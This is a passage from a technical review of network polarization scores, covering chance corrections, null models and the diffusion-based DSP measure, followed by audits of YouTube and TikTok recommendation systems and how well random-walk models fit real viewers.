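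They tested the correction by measuring how well each score separates polarized from non-polarized topics in the 203 Twitter networks described earlier. To label the 183 new networks, a researcher checked samples of tweets for signs such as us-versus-them language or harsh criticism of opponents from both sides. Every network with "election" in a hashtag was classed as polarized. About 47 percent of the 203 networks were labeled polarized. The labels are not completely independent of the links, because each sample included tweets by the ten best-connected users on either side of an algorithmic split.

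The test used a Gini coefficient that is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. It differs from the Gini coefficient that measures how unevenly links are spread. Before correction, the eight scores had coefficients from 0.20 to 0.53. Modularity and the betweenness score did worst, RWC had 0.34, the two E-I indices had about 0.4, and adaptive RWC had 0.53. A coefficient of 0.20 means that a polarized network ranks above a non-polarized one only 60 percent of the time.

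Subtracting the random score improved the coefficients by 38 to 220 percent, and every corrected score beat the best uncorrected one. Adaptive RWC and the two E-I indices did best overall, and the adaptive E-I index did best when false alarms had to be rare. Averaging all eight corrected scores gave the right order 87 percent of the time, no better than the best single scores, while a decision tree that combined them reached 90 percent. Once the effects of size and degree were removed, counting links worked about as well as simulating walks on these networks. The gains held for small and large networks and for two other partitioning methods. But all 203 networks came from Twitter, mostly from one Finnish election, so it is unclear how far the result applies to friendship or recommendation networks.

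### Should the copies keep their labels?

Preti and colleagues object that the correction leaves open whether nodes should keep their original colours when the links are shuffled, or whether an algorithm should colour each shuffled copy again.

The sign of the result can depend on whether the nodes keep their group labels in the random graphs or an algorithm finds new groups in each one. Suppose six nodes form a ring, with three neighbouring nodes red and the other three blue. Four links stay within a colour and two cross, so the flipped E-I index is 0.33. There are 70 possible networks in which each of these six nodes has two links: 60 rings and 10 pairs of separate triangles. If the nodes keep their colours, 60 percent of the links cross on average, because 9 of the 15 possible pairs have different colours. The average index is then −0.2, so the original ring is more segregated than the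 random graphs. If an algorithm instead finds the best split into halves for each network, the index is 0.33 for every ring and 1 for every pair of triangles. The average is then about 0.43, so the original ring is less segregated than the random graphs.

| Colours in the copies | Score of the ring | Average score of the copies | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 0.33 | −0.20 | 0.53 |
| Found again | 0.33 | 0.43 | −0.10 |

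If the colours came from outside the network, the ring is clearly segregated, because random links would mix them more. If an algorithm chose the colours, the ring is not unusual, because the algorithm would find even more segregated groups in the average random copy. The copies should therefore get their labels in the same way as the original network. Salloum and colleagues used METIS to draw their groups, so they ran it again on each copy. Labels based on party membership or coded channels should stay fixed.

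Comparing an algorithm's groups with randomly assigned ones makes almost any division the algorithm finds look significant. McDiarmid and Skerman prove that a random division of any graph has a slightly negative modularity on average. Shuffling the links while keeping the algorithm's groups has the same flaw. In a retweet network about the Irish abortion referendum, *Dynamics of temporal influence in polarised networks* reports a modularity of 0.22, which falls to 0.0004 after randomisation with the configuration model. The second figure is what one would expect if the groups were carried over from the original network, and it doesn't show how high a modularity an algorithm could find in the shuffled one.

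### When the correction makes scores worse

Preti and colleagues also tested the correction on graphs where the right answer is known. It lowered several scores for a ring of 5,000 nodes, half red and half blue, although the ring is almost completely divided, with only two links joining red nodes to blue ones. In a ring where the colours alternate, every link joins a red node to a blue one, but the correction moved some negative scores towards zero or made them positive. It also moved scores away from the right answer on barbells (two dense clusters joined by a chain), especially when one group was much larger than the other.

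Each of these errors can arise from simple arithmetic. Shuffling the links of a large ring while keeping its degrees gives a handful of smaller rings, which an algorithm can split in half by cutting at most two links. If the algorithm chooses new groups for each copy, the copies have a flipped E-I index of almost 1, so the corrected score of the original divided ring is close to 0. Subtracting the average over the copies raises a score when that average is negative. Boundary polarization is often negative on random graphs, so a value of −0.4 with an average of −0.3 becomes −0.1.

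When groups differ in size, subtracting the random-graph average lowers the maximum possible score. If the randomized copies keep a 90/10 split and all nodes have similar degrees, their flipped E-I index averages 0.64, so complete separation scores only 0.36 after the correction. Newman's assortativity coefficient avoids this because its denominator rescales the score so that complete separation equals 1.

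Comparing a network with shuffled copies that keep its degrees can also hide real segregation. In the earlier example of two accounts with 100 retweeters each and a single link between them, RWC is 1 for both the original network and its copies, so the corrected score is 0. If the two accounts belong to rival party leaders, however, their high degrees are partly a result of the division that the score should detect. Party labels from outside the network would solve the problem here. The flipped E-I index of the original network is 0.99, while after shuffling about half of the links would run between parties and the index would be near 0.

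Defenders of the correction can reply that it is meant to rank real networks, and that it improved the ranking for all eight scores. Retweet networks do not look like rings or barbells. Salloum and colleagues also argue that the number of links depends on how active people are and how researchers collect data, neither of which is polarization, and that popular accounts tend to become more popular regardless of polarization. They call the correction a patch. If readers need to interpret a value, they suggest publishing the original score next to its average in random graphs. They also suggest using algorithms that test whether the groups could be due to chance, and giving a score of zero when they could.

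Preti and colleagues also criticise how much computation this correction requires. With 500 randomised copies of each network, correcting the 203 networks means finding more than 100,000 partitions and calculating every score as many times. They prefer a score with the null model built into its definition.

### Subtracting a baseline only once

Bal and Bojanowski's package, netseg, lets analysts choose the null model. Most published code compares a network with uniformly random graphs of the same density, which Bal and Bojanowski consider a very low bar. netseg accepts any collection of graphs as a sample from a null model. These can be configuration-model copies or simulations of a network without some mechanism, such as a preference for similar people.

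The package also avoids correcting for chance twice. If 91 percent of links stay within two equally active groups, modularity already subtracts the 50 percent expected by chance, which gives 0.41. An analyst who subtracts 50 percent again, because that is the within-group share in the random copies, gets −0.09 and wrongly concludes that the groups link to each other more than chance would predict. RWC's formula doesn't subtract a chance baseline, so the only correction is to subtract the average RWC of the random copies.

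Modularity subtracts the links expected by chance for a given pair of groups, but it does not correct for the search for the best groups, which is why Leiden could reach a modularity of 0.277 on random graphs. Subtracting the average modularity of random copies, each partitioned afresh, corrects for this search without subtracting the same baseline twice. netseg takes the groups as input, so this part of the comparison still depends on how the analyst obtained them.

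### More than two groups

Some debates have more than two camps. The E-I index, assortativity and modularity work for any number of groups, and netseg extends most other indices to several groups. But letting an algorithm also choose the number of groups gives it more freedom to find structure in noise.

Random graphs can have high modularity even though they have no built-in groups. McDiarmid and Skerman explain that a random graph with three links per node almost always contains a ring that passes through every node once. This ring contains two thirds of all links. If it is cut into many long arcs and each arc is treated as a group, nearly all of the ring's links stay inside an arc, while the share expected by chance shrinks as the number of arcs grows. The modularity therefore approaches 0.67. With only two groups, modularity can't exceed 0.5.

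A graph that has high modularity when divided into many groups can also be divided into two with at least half that modularity, because merging the groups at random into two keeps half of it on average. A debate with several camps and a modularity of 0.6 can therefore always be presented as two-sided, with a modularity of at least 0.3.

Algorithms that maximise modularity can also miss small groups. In a graph with m links, they never split a separate piece that has fewer than √(2m) links. With 20,000 links this limit is 200, so the algorithm merges two rival camps of 90 links each if one link joins them and none connects them to the rest of the network. In simulations by Stępień and colleagues, the modularity of Leiden groups never detected polarization within a minority a tenth or a fifth the size of the majority. Five of the eight scores they tested also indicated more polarization in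 small groups than in large groups built the same way.

### Labels on a scale

With only two colours, a moderate and an extremist on the same side also get the same label. Bassolas and Nicosia's map of Brexit constituencies showed how much segregation such labels can create. A graded label, such as an opinion between −1 and 1, avoids the cut-off between the two sides.

Moran's I, a measure from geography that netseg includes, works with such labels. It takes the product of the two linked nodes' differences from the average opinion, averages this over all links, and divides the result by the variance of the opinions. If the red pages of the six-page graph have the opinion −1 and the blue pages 1, Moran's I is 0.5, the same as the flipped E-I index. If r3 and b1 are instead moderates, with opinions of −0.2 and 0.2, it falls to 0.36. The crossing link from r3 to b1 then contributes little because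 the two pages disagree only slightly, while the one from b2 to r1 still joins two extremes.

Stępień and colleagues propose another measure, the average difference in opinion between a person and the endpoint of a three-step random walk from that person. With opinions of −1 and 1, this is twice the chance that the walk ends on the other side. On the six-page graph, three quarters of walks from blue pages end on red ones and a quarter of walks from red pages end on blue ones. Half of all walks therefore end on the other colour, so the measure is exactly 1, the same as if colours played no role. For fixed opinions the value falls as groups separate, so a low value can mean either that people agree or that they never meet anyone who disagrees.

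Graded opinions bring their own problem because people influence each other. Stępień and colleagues kept a minority of 100 people and its internal links the same while they changed the majority around it. When opinions were fixed, the majority explained at most about 1 percent of the variation in the minority's scores. When people adjusted their opinions towards those of their contacts, it explained up to 13 percent. Whether this is seen as a measurement error or as influence that the score should record, comparing the scores of minorities in different networks is risky.

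### Growing groups from a seed

Dividing a whole network forces everyone into a group, including people who belong to no echo chamber. Safarpoor Dehkordi, Bonchi and colleagues (2026), in *JECHO*, instead look for one group at a time. They define an echo chamber as a group whose members' opinions vary little, whose average opinion is far from that of the whole network, and which has few outgoing links relative to internal ones. In the six-page graph, the ratio of outgoing to internal links is 0.2 for the red pages (one to five) and 0.5 for the blue pages (two to four).

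Finding the group with the lowest ratio is NP-hard, so JECHO uses a heuristic. It ranks the people with the most extreme opinions by how closely they agree with their contacts, giving more weight to contacts with whom they share many other contacts. The highest-ranked person becomes the seed. JECHO then adds neighbours whose opinions have the same sign, giving priority to those with most of their links inside the group, and keeps the most isolated group of at least ten people that met the other conditions. It repeats this from further seeds and returns the best result.

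JECHO found a valid echo chamber in 94 percent of experimental runs, compared with 50 percent for SEDA and 29 percent for EchoGAE, two earlier methods that work on the whole network. On a social network of 1.63 million people, JECHO took less than two hours, while SEDA did not finish in twelve. However, the comparison measured success by JECHO's own definition, and most of the networks used simulated opinions. The only two with real opinions had fewer than 600 people each.

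A null model is still needed when a group is grown from a seed. JECHO keeps the most isolated group from many attempts, just as METIS keeps the best of many splits, and some groups in a random graph will be more isolated than others by chance. A ratio of 0.4 is therefore hard to interpret without running the same search on shuffled copies of the network.

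## Diffusion-based Structural Polarization

Correcting a polarization score for chance after computing it requires scoring hundreds of random copies of every network, and on some simple graphs the correction makes the score worse. Diffusion-based Structural Polarization (DSP), which Preti and colleagues released in December 2025 ahead of WSDM 2026, includes the comparison with chance in its formula. It also drops RWC's influencers, whose overlap with the starting users pushes RWC above zero on random graphs. Instead, every node is both a starting point and an end point.

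### How the score works

A random walk starts at node w. At each step it follows a random link with probability α, and otherwise it jumps back to w. In the long run it spends a fixed share of its time at each node. DSP discards the share spent at w, because otherwise the walk's visits to w would count as contact with w's own group. It then rescales the other shares so that they add up to 1, and π_w(v) is the rescaled share at v.

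The exposure of v to red is the fraction of what arrives at v that started at red nodes:

h_R(v) = Σ π_w(v) over red w / Σ π_w(v) over all w.

Exposure to blue, h_B(v), works the same way, and the two add up to 1.

DSP is the average result over many rounds. In each round, a coin toss decides the colour, a random node v of that colour becomes the target, and one group is chosen as the source. The result is v's exposure to the source group, counted as positive if v belongs to that group and negative if it doesn't.

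In a network of n nodes with |R| red and |B| blue ones, a red target gets red as its source group with probability |B|/(n − 1) and blue with probability (|R| − 1)/(n − 1), so each group's weight depends on the size of the other. Suppose seven red and three blue nodes all link to one another. A red node receives equally strong walks from six red and three blue nodes, so its exposures are 6/9 to red and 3/9 to blue. The weights above give 3/9 · 6/9 − 6/9 · 3/9 = 0, which is correct because the groups are not segregated. Equal weights would give ½ · 6/9 − ½ · 3/9 = 1/6.

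Averaging over both target colours gives the published formula:

DSP = (1 / 2|R|) Σ over red v of [ |B|/(n − 1) · h_R(v) − (|R| − 1)/(n − 1) · h_B(v) ]

 + (1 / 2|B|) Σ over blue v of [ |R|/(n − 1) · h_B(v) − (|B| − 1)/(n − 1) · h_R(v) ].

Because the two exposures add up to 1, the first bracket equals h_R(v) − (|R| − 1)/(n − 1). That is a red node's exposure to red minus the share of the other nodes that are red. If H_R is the average exposure of red nodes to red, and H_B that of blue nodes to blue, then

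DSP = ½ · [H_R + H_B − (n − 2)/(n − 1)].

In a large network this is close to ½ · (H_R + H_B − 1). RWC is P_RR + P_BB − 1, so DSP is roughly half of an RWC in which every node is an end point. DSP ranges from about −½, when walks reach only nodes of the other colour, to about ½, when they reach only nodes of their own.

Preti and colleagues also define DSP for k colours and give its range as roughly −1/k to 1/k. The upper limit looks wrong for more than two colours. With three equal groups and no links between them, every node's exposure to its own group is 1 and the baseline is about 1/3, so the score is about 2/3.

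### Arrivals, not departures

The six-page graph shows what the score responds to. With α = 1/2, the exposures are:

| Page | Exposure to its own colour | Hitting time of the other colour |
|---|---|---|
| r1 | 0.46 | 6 |
| r2 | 0.65 | 6 |
| r3 | 0.72 | 4 |
| b1 | 0.54 | 2 |
| b2 | 0.82 | 2 |
| b3 | undefined | 3 |

Page r1 has the lowest exposure to its own colour, yet a reader who starts there is among the slowest to leave the red pages. Exposure depends on where a page's readers come from, and r1 receives links from two blue pages. Ballester and Vorsatz's index depends instead on where readers go after starting at a page, so r1 and r2 scored highest on it. The direction doesn't matter much when links work both ways, but recommendations often run only one way.

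No walk from another page reaches b3, so its exposure is undefined (0 divided by 0). Leaving it out as a target, while keeping the walks that start there, gives a DSP of 0.24. The problem does not arise in the published tests, which use networks of Twitter users and legislators with two-way links. It would be common in recommendation graphs. In the music recommender described earlier, over a third of the songs appeared on no list. Nobody has published a test of DSP on a recommendation graph, and anyone who runs one will need a rule for items that no walk from another item reaches.

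### Reference graphs

Preti and colleagues wanted a score that is correct on simple graphs where the right answer is obvious. On a clique, where every node links to every other, the score should be zero for any split, because every node has the same access to both groups. On a random graph with random colours, it should average zero, because any pattern is due to chance. A graph in which neighbours always differ in colour should score below zero. If cutting a few links separates the colours completely, the score should be close to its maximum.

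DSP is exactly zero on every two-coloured clique. Every π_w(v) is 1/(n − 1), so the calculation for ten nodes works for a clique of any size. On a clique of 5,000 nodes, RWC and its adaptive version scored above zero. The dipole score was above zero when the groups were the same size, and the flipped E-I index was above zero when their sizes differed.

On a ring whose colours alternate, the DSP score depends on α. By symmetry, every node has the same exposure z to its own colour, so DSP is about z − ½. On a long ring, the share of a walk's time spent at distance d from its start is proportional to λ^d, where λ = (1 − √(1 − α²))/α. Nodes of the same colour are an even number of steps apart, so z = λ/(1 + λ). The score is about −0.35 for α = 0.35 and −0.14 for α = 0.85. It approaches −½ when walks rarely get past the starting node's neighbours and 0 when they almost never restart.

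A ring with one red and one blue arc, and a barbell of two cliques joined by a chain, should both score near the maximum. DSP gave both near-maximum scores, with equal groups and with a 90/10 split. Across all these graphs, only DSP and the adaptive E-I index behaved as required. The simple repair of RWC, which keeps influencers (the best-connected nodes) out of the starting set, failed on the two-arc ring, where it gave 0. Every node in a ring has two links, so none is better connected than the others.

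### Ten measures on random graphs

The test that exposed the biases of the E-I index and RWC covered ten existing measures. It used 1,000 randomly coloured graphs of 10,000 nodes for each of nine combinations of density and group size. The table shows the average scores for the sparsest and densest graphs, rescaled so that the maximum is 1. Cross-community affinity compares the colours of a node's neighbours, and of their neighbours, with the node's own colour.

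| Measure | 3 links, 50/50 | 3 links, 70/30 | 3 links, 90/10 | 9 links, 50/50 | 9 links, 70/30 | 9 links, 90/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive E-I | 0 | 0 | −0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Assortativity | −0.001 | −0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Modularity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E-I (flipped) | 0 | 0.160 | 0.640 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.640 |
| Cross-community affinity | 0 | 0.161 | 0.634 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.640 |
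| RWC | 0.079 | 0.080 | 0.088 | 0.082 | 0.083 | 0.089 |
| Adaptive RWC | 0.115 | 0.115 | 0.115 | 0.108 | 0.108 | 0.108 |
| Betweenness controversy | 0.298 | 0.299 | 0.303 | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.071 |
| Dipole score | 0.444 | 0.194 | 0.050 | 0.214 | 0.052 | 0.018 |
| Boundary polarization | −0.187 | −0.039 | 0.260 | −0.572 | −0.342 | 0.337 |

DSP averaged close to zero in all nine settings. So did modularity, as Preti and colleagues expected. Of the remaining measures, they report near-zero scores throughout only for the adaptive E-I index, but assortativity is also within 0.001 of zero in their table.

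They reject assortativity for other reasons. On a clique it equals −1/(n − 1), which is slightly negative, but with 5,000 nodes that is only −0.0002, so this objection matters little in practice. The more serious objection is that networks with very different communities can have the same assortativity.

Bal and Bojanowski object that uniform random graphs are too easy a test. The adaptive E-I index passes every test that DSP passes, and it needs only link counts and group sizes. The case for DSP therefore depends on networks where some nodes have many more links than others, or where the position of the links between groups matters.

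### Hubs, activity and the choice of groups

Hubs alone do not move DSP's average away from zero. If colours are assigned at random on any fixed graph in which every node can be reached, the average DSP over all colourings is zero, whether the graph is a clique, a star or a retweet network. A red node v receives its arrivals in fixed proportions from the other nodes, each of which is red with probability (|R| − 1)/(n − 1), so its expected exposure to red equals the baseline that the formula subtracts. The same holds for blue nodes.

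In real networks, though, users of one colour may have more links than users of the other. Suppose a very large network has two equally large groups, red users have nine links each, blue users have three, and links are otherwise independent of colour. Red users then hold three quarters of all link ends, and the adaptive E-I index is 0.25.

DSP does much better. For walks so short that they end at a neighbour, it is −0.04. A walk from a red user reaches any given neighbour one time in nine, while a walk from a blue user does so one time in three. This offsets the larger number of red neighbours, but not perfectly for people with few links. A blue user's three neighbours are all red 42 percent of the time, which makes that user's exposure to red 1. On average, exposure to red is 0.61 for blue users and 0.54 for red users. DSP is half the difference, and it is negative because blue users have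 the higher exposure.

Groups that an algorithm finds are a bigger problem, because their colours are not random. DSP corrects for group sizes, but not for the search that produced the groups. In the earlier example of two linked accounts with 100 retweeters each, DSP is 0.47 for α = 0.85 if METIS puts each account with its own retweeters. As with RWC, a shuffled copy with the same degrees would score about as high.

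The size of the surrounding majority also matters when the two halves of DSP are read separately. The audit by Stępień and colleagues, which changed only the majority around a minority, did not include DSP. In an example with 100 blue users, each with nine links inside their group and one outside, the red group grows from 100 to 900 users while the 100 crossing links stay the same. If walks end at a neighbour, blue users' exposure to blue stays at 0.9, but their baseline falls from about 0.5 to 0.1. The blue part of the score doubles from 0.40 to 0.80, while the red part falls from 0.40 to 0.09. The overall score rises only from 0.40 to 0.44.

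### Real networks and two null models

Preti and colleagues computed DSP on the 183 Finnish election networks that Salloum and colleagues had labelled as polarized or non-polarized, using METIS and a second algorithm to split each network into groups. With α = 0.85, a randomly chosen polarized network had a higher DSP than a randomly chosen non-polarized one 68 percent of the time. RWC did about as well. The test was meant only to show that DSP keeps RWC's ability to tell the two kinds of network apart.

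All of Salloum and colleagues' chance-corrected scores did better than this on a nearly identical set of networks, probably in part because their correction accounts for the algorithm's search for groups.

Labels from outside the network give a clearer result. For the 2010 US midterm campaign, where earlier researchers had classified the users, DSP was 0.41 for retweets and 0.06 for mentions, which often cross party lines. The dipole scores were closer together, at 0.77 for retweets and 0.64 for mentions.

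A further experiment compared each Finnish network's DSP with the average DSP of 100 random networks from each of two null models. The first was the configuration model. The second, from *Polaris* (Preti, Gionis and colleagues, 2024), preserves every node's degree and the number of links between each pair of colours. It repeatedly picks two links and swaps their ends, but only if these link counts stay the same. For example, it never swaps the ends of a red-red link and a blue-blue link, because that would create two red-blue links.

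Networks with a higher DSP were closer to their Polaris averages. In strongly divided networks, then, the number of crossing links explains most of the score, and their position adds little. In weakly divided networks a gap remained, so other structural features must contribute.

The configuration-model result is harder to interpret. Preti and colleagues describe a fairly constant gap between the average scores of the randomized copies and the observed scores, and conclude that degrees have a similar influence in every network. But if the copies kept the original colours, shuffling would remove most of the division. In tests on eleven labelled networks, plain configuration-model copies lost much of the original assortativity. The copies' DSP should then be near zero, and the gap should grow with the observed score. A constant gap would mean that the copies' scores rise with the observed ones,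 which could happen if an algorithm divided each copy into new groups. In that case DSP is well above zero on random networks with realistic degrees, so a raw value still needs a baseline.

### The cost of using every node

Computing DSP exactly requires a separate walk distribution from every node. On a graph of a million pages with ten links each, one distribution takes about 30 passes over the links, or 300 million steps, at α = 0.85 for an error of 1 percent. All million distributions take 3 × 10¹⁴ steps, about a million times as many as computing the exact bubble radii for a session of 20 clicks.

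Preti and colleagues tested estimating the score from a random sample of nodes. For 61 of the Finnish networks, they drew 50 samples of each size and compared the results with the exact score. Good estimates required at least 20 percent of the nodes, and estimates that varied little from sample to sample required at least 40 percent. Smaller samples still ranked polarized and non-polarized networks about as well as the full calculation.

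These are large fractions compared with opinion polls, which need only about a thousand people however large the country. The reason may be that a user with one or two links gets most of their arrivals from a few nearby nodes, and a small sample can easily miss all of them. Preti and colleagues expect the necessary share to fall as networks grow, but they leave the proof for later work.

### The US Congress and the restart probability

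Networks of members of Congress have reliable labels because every legislator's party is public. Preti and colleagues studied the House and the Senate from the 93rd Congress to the 114th (1973–2017). One set of networks links legislators who co-sponsored the same bills, leaving out bills with more than 25 co-sponsors. The other links legislators who voted the same way. In both, the walks are more likely to follow a link between legislators who co-sponsored bills together or voted the same way more often.

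DSP generally rose over the period. The DSP scores of the two kinds of network had a correlation of 0.73 in the House and 0.59 in the Senate, with rank correlations of 0.70 and 0.74, respectively. On the co-sponsorship networks, DSP stayed below 0.16, which Preti and colleagues call low.

How low that is depends on α. In a large, dense network with two equal groups and a flipped E-I index of x, a walk is on its starting side after k steps with probability (1 + x^k)/2. Averaging over the steps gives

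DSP ≈ (1 − α) · x / (2 · (1 − αx)).

| Links that cross | x | DSP, α near 0 | DSP, α = 0.35 | DSP, α = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| 5% | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

If the Congress walks used α = 0.85, a score of 0.16 corresponds to about 12 percent of co-sponsorship ties crossing party lines, and few people would call that a weak division. Longer walks have more chances to cross and come back, which pulls the score towards zero. On the Finnish networks, scores were slightly lower for α = 0.85 than for α = 0.35, while the share of correctly ranked pairs was 68 percent for α = 0.85 and 64 percent for α = 0.35.

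DSP therefore replaces RWC's arbitrary number of influencers with another setting the analyst has to choose, α. Changing α leaves the average score on randomly coloured graphs at zero but changes every other score, so DSP scores are comparable only when they use the same α.

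## The random walker as a model of a user

Drawing conclusions about people from a recommendation graph requires a model of how they browse, and walk-based scores use a random walker. The walker clicks on a recommendation at every step and never searches or arrives from another site. It has no memory or preferences, and it picks links either with equal probability or according to their position in the list. The graph stays fixed throughout the walk and is the same for every user. PageRank adds random jumps, and total exposure lets the walker stop, but both keep the other assumptions.

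### Leaving the recommendations

According to *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015), earlier counts credited recommendations with roughly 10 to 30 percent of website activity, so most page views come about in other ways. Even that share probably overstates the effect of recommendations, because someone who buys gloves on Amazon and clicks on a recommended hat might have searched for a hat anyway.

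The same problem affects research on extreme videos. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that tracked the web browsing of a large representative sample and found that people often reached YouTube videos through links on other sites. In another study, people who watched extreme channels tended to be subscribed to them already.

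Occasional departures from the recommendations can greatly change an uncapped score. In Fabbri and colleagues' smaller YouTube graph with ten links per video, the worst harmful video had a score of 719 clicks. About 52 percent of the videos are neutral, so if a viewer ignores the recommendations once in 20 clicks and opens a random video, each click has at least a 0.05 × 0.52 = 2.6 percent chance of reaching a neutral one. The average wait is then at most 38 clicks. It is longer if the viewer looks for more harmful videos, so the score also depends on what viewers search for.

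On TikTok's "For You" feed, nearly everything people see is recommended, so the assumption fits better there. But the feed has no fixed links from one video to the next, so there is no item-to-item graph to walk on.

### Early audits of YouTube

In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued that YouTube's recommendations seemed to "constantly up the stakes". *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2020), by Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, was an influential early test of this idea. According to Liu and colleagues, it covered 349 channels, more than 330,000 videos and nearly 6 million people who had commented on them. People who commented on "alt-lite" or "intellectual dark web" channels were more likely to later comment on more extreme "alt-right" channels. Recommendations often led from the two milder categories to alt-right channels, but the researchers found none that led directly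 there from mainstream media.

Fabbri and colleagues later built their YouTube graphs from this collection. The collection showed that a route to extreme channels existed, but not whether recommendations or viewers' own interests had led people to follow it.

Other researchers then followed recommendations by a fixed rule. Brown and colleagues asked participants to log into their own YouTube accounts and always click the recommendation in the same position, such as first or second, for more than 20 steps. The participants' politics had only a modest correlation with the slant of the recommended videos, and the recommendations leaned to the centre-right for everyone. Haroon and colleagues used 100,000 automated accounts, known as sock puppets, and reported in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* that videos became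 slightly more extreme further along the trail. At most 2.5 percent of recommendations came from channels in categories such as alt-right or conspiracy, yet over 32 percent of users met at least one such recommendation. These figures are compatible because, if 2 percent of recommendations are problematic, a third of users will meet one within 20 independent recommendations.

The audits differ on which way recommendations lean politically. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* reports that new accounts received mostly left-leaning political videos, and that a left-leaning viewing profile was harder to escape than a right-leaning one. The studies used different accounts, dates and ways of scoring videos, so their results may conflict less than they seem to.

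### Taste and the amplification paradox

Recommendations seem to lead towards extreme videos, yet records of real viewers show that people mostly reach such videos in other ways. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) calls this the amplification paradox and offers an explanation based on viewers' tastes.

The researchers simulated 600 users and 600 items on five topics, from Far Left to Far Right. The extreme topics appealed strongly to a few users, while the Center topic had broader appeal. For a given user, the recommender found the ten users with the most similar histories and suggested 20 items those ten had chosen. Once the recommender had learned from everyone's choices, the researchers gave a user a new history containing a single item and compared two ways of choosing from the 20 suggestions.

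Users who chose at random, as in a blind audit, were recommended more and more extreme items wherever they started. For those who started with a Far Right item, the share of Far Right recommendations rose from about 13 to 17 percent over 20 steps. Far Right items made up 12.5 percent of the catalogue, so the drift was real but small.

Other users were more likely to choose items that suited their tastes. Those who started in the Center rarely saw or chose extreme items, while those who started with a Far Right item saw about as many extreme items as the blind users did. On average, users chose extreme items less often than they would have by picking from the whole catalogue according to taste.

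Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also use that last comparison to define amplification. If a user would choose Left items 25 percent of the time from the full catalogue but ends up with 50 percent, the recommender has amplified them. Because the baseline assumes the user can survey the whole catalogue, which nobody can, a recommender that introduces someone to extreme videos they like but would never have found does not amplify them under this definition. Tastes in the model are fixed, so it cannot represent people who acquire a taste for extreme content because the recommender keeps suggesting it. The researchers used one set of parameters and present the model as a possible explanation, not a realistic copy of YouTube. They also note that the explanation depends on how few people like a topic, so it would apply equally to videos about Japanese carpentry.

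A reader's taste can change walk-based scores a great deal, even when the graph stays the same. In the six-page example, the only way out of red is the link from r3 to b1. If a reader at r3 clicks on that link with probability p, the hitting time from r1 is 3/p. The usual walker has p = 1/2, which gives a hitting time of 6. A reader who is three times as likely to click on a red page as on a blue one needs 12 clicks on average, and a reader with the opposite taste needs 4.

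### Bots that copy real viewers

Rule-following accounts show where recommendations lead, and browsing records show what people watch, but neither shows what the same person would have watched under the other condition. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) compared the two directly. The study used 125 viewing histories, most from people who watched far-right videos, selected from a panel of 87,988 people in the United States.

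For each history, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about each. One account then watched the next 60 videos in the real person's history. Each of the others followed a rule for 60 videos. One always took the top sidebar recommendation, one picked at random from the first 30 in the sidebar, and one picked at random from the first 15 on the homepage.

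The rule-following accounts watched videos that were less partisan on average than those watched by the account that copied the real person. The difference was small for people who watched mostly centrist videos and grew with the amount of far-right content in their history. In regressions, the baseline gap was 0.016 for random sidebar choices, 0.029 for the top recommendation and 0.047 for random homepage choices, on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.08. Each far-right video among the first 60 added 0.002 to 0.003 to the gap, so 30 of them added roughly one standard deviation. The regressions explained only 3 to 7 percent of the variation, so the gap differed greatly from video to video.

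The account that picked at random from the sidebar is a random walker on a personalised graph. For heavy viewers of far-right videos, this walker underestimated how much partisan content they watched, because they sought it out. The simulation by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggests that a random walker overestimates how much of this content people with little interest in it watch.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that people's own preferences mattered most, at least after YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019. The study cannot show what the earlier algorithm did. It also excluded viewing on phones, gave every video on a channel the same partisan score, and compressed months of viewing into two or three days. The preferences came from people who had already used YouTube, so the study does not show how they acquired them.

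### Memory, rank and a changing graph

People seldom want to watch the same video again straight away, but a random walker may return to it many times. In the six-page example, a reader who starts at r1 and never opens a page twice reaches a blue page after two clicks (through r3) or three (through r2, then r3). The average is 2.5, compared with 6 for the random walker. The gap is large because the red group has only three pages. A reader can avoid repeats for much longer among thousands of similar videos, so memory should matter less there.

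The results also depend on how rank is assumed to affect clicks. In the experiment with copied histories, the top sidebar recommendation was more moderate than the rest of the sidebar. A score that assumes users are equally likely to click any recommendation would therefore describe a somewhat more partisan path than one that assumes they click the top link. Neither assumption fits a person who reads the titles before choosing.

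Recommendation lists also change. Roth, Mazières and Menezes (2020), in *Tubes & Bubbles*, requested the suggestions for each of 684 YouTube videos about every ten minutes for almost two weeks, without logging in. Most videos had a core of about 20 to 30 suggestions that appeared repeatedly. This core was fairly stable for a couple of days, so a fixed graph is a reasonable model of one browsing session. But by the end, 58 percent of the core suggestions were new on average. Almost four in five of the final suggestions had already been within three clicks of the video at the start, so individual links changed faster than the neighbourhood they belonged to.

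Personalised recommendations change faster because they respond to the viewer. In a second experiment, Hosseinmardi and colleagues had accounts watch far-right videos and then switch to videos from a centrist viewer's history. After 30 to 40 of the centrist viewer's videos, far-right videos had almost disappeared from the sidebar, whether the account had already watched 30 or 120 far-right videos. A few remained on the homepage even after 90 videos, and a longer far-right history slowed the change there. A hitting time on a fixed graph does not capture this effect, because on YouTube the first few moderate videos make further moderate recommendations more likely.

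*Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (2026) shows how much recommendations can differ between accounts. For this audit, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues ran 323 week-long tests with automated accounts in New York, Texas and Georgia. Each partisan account watched up to 400 Democratic or Republican videos on the first day, then spent six days watching what TikTok recommended. The accounts received more than 280,000 recommendations.

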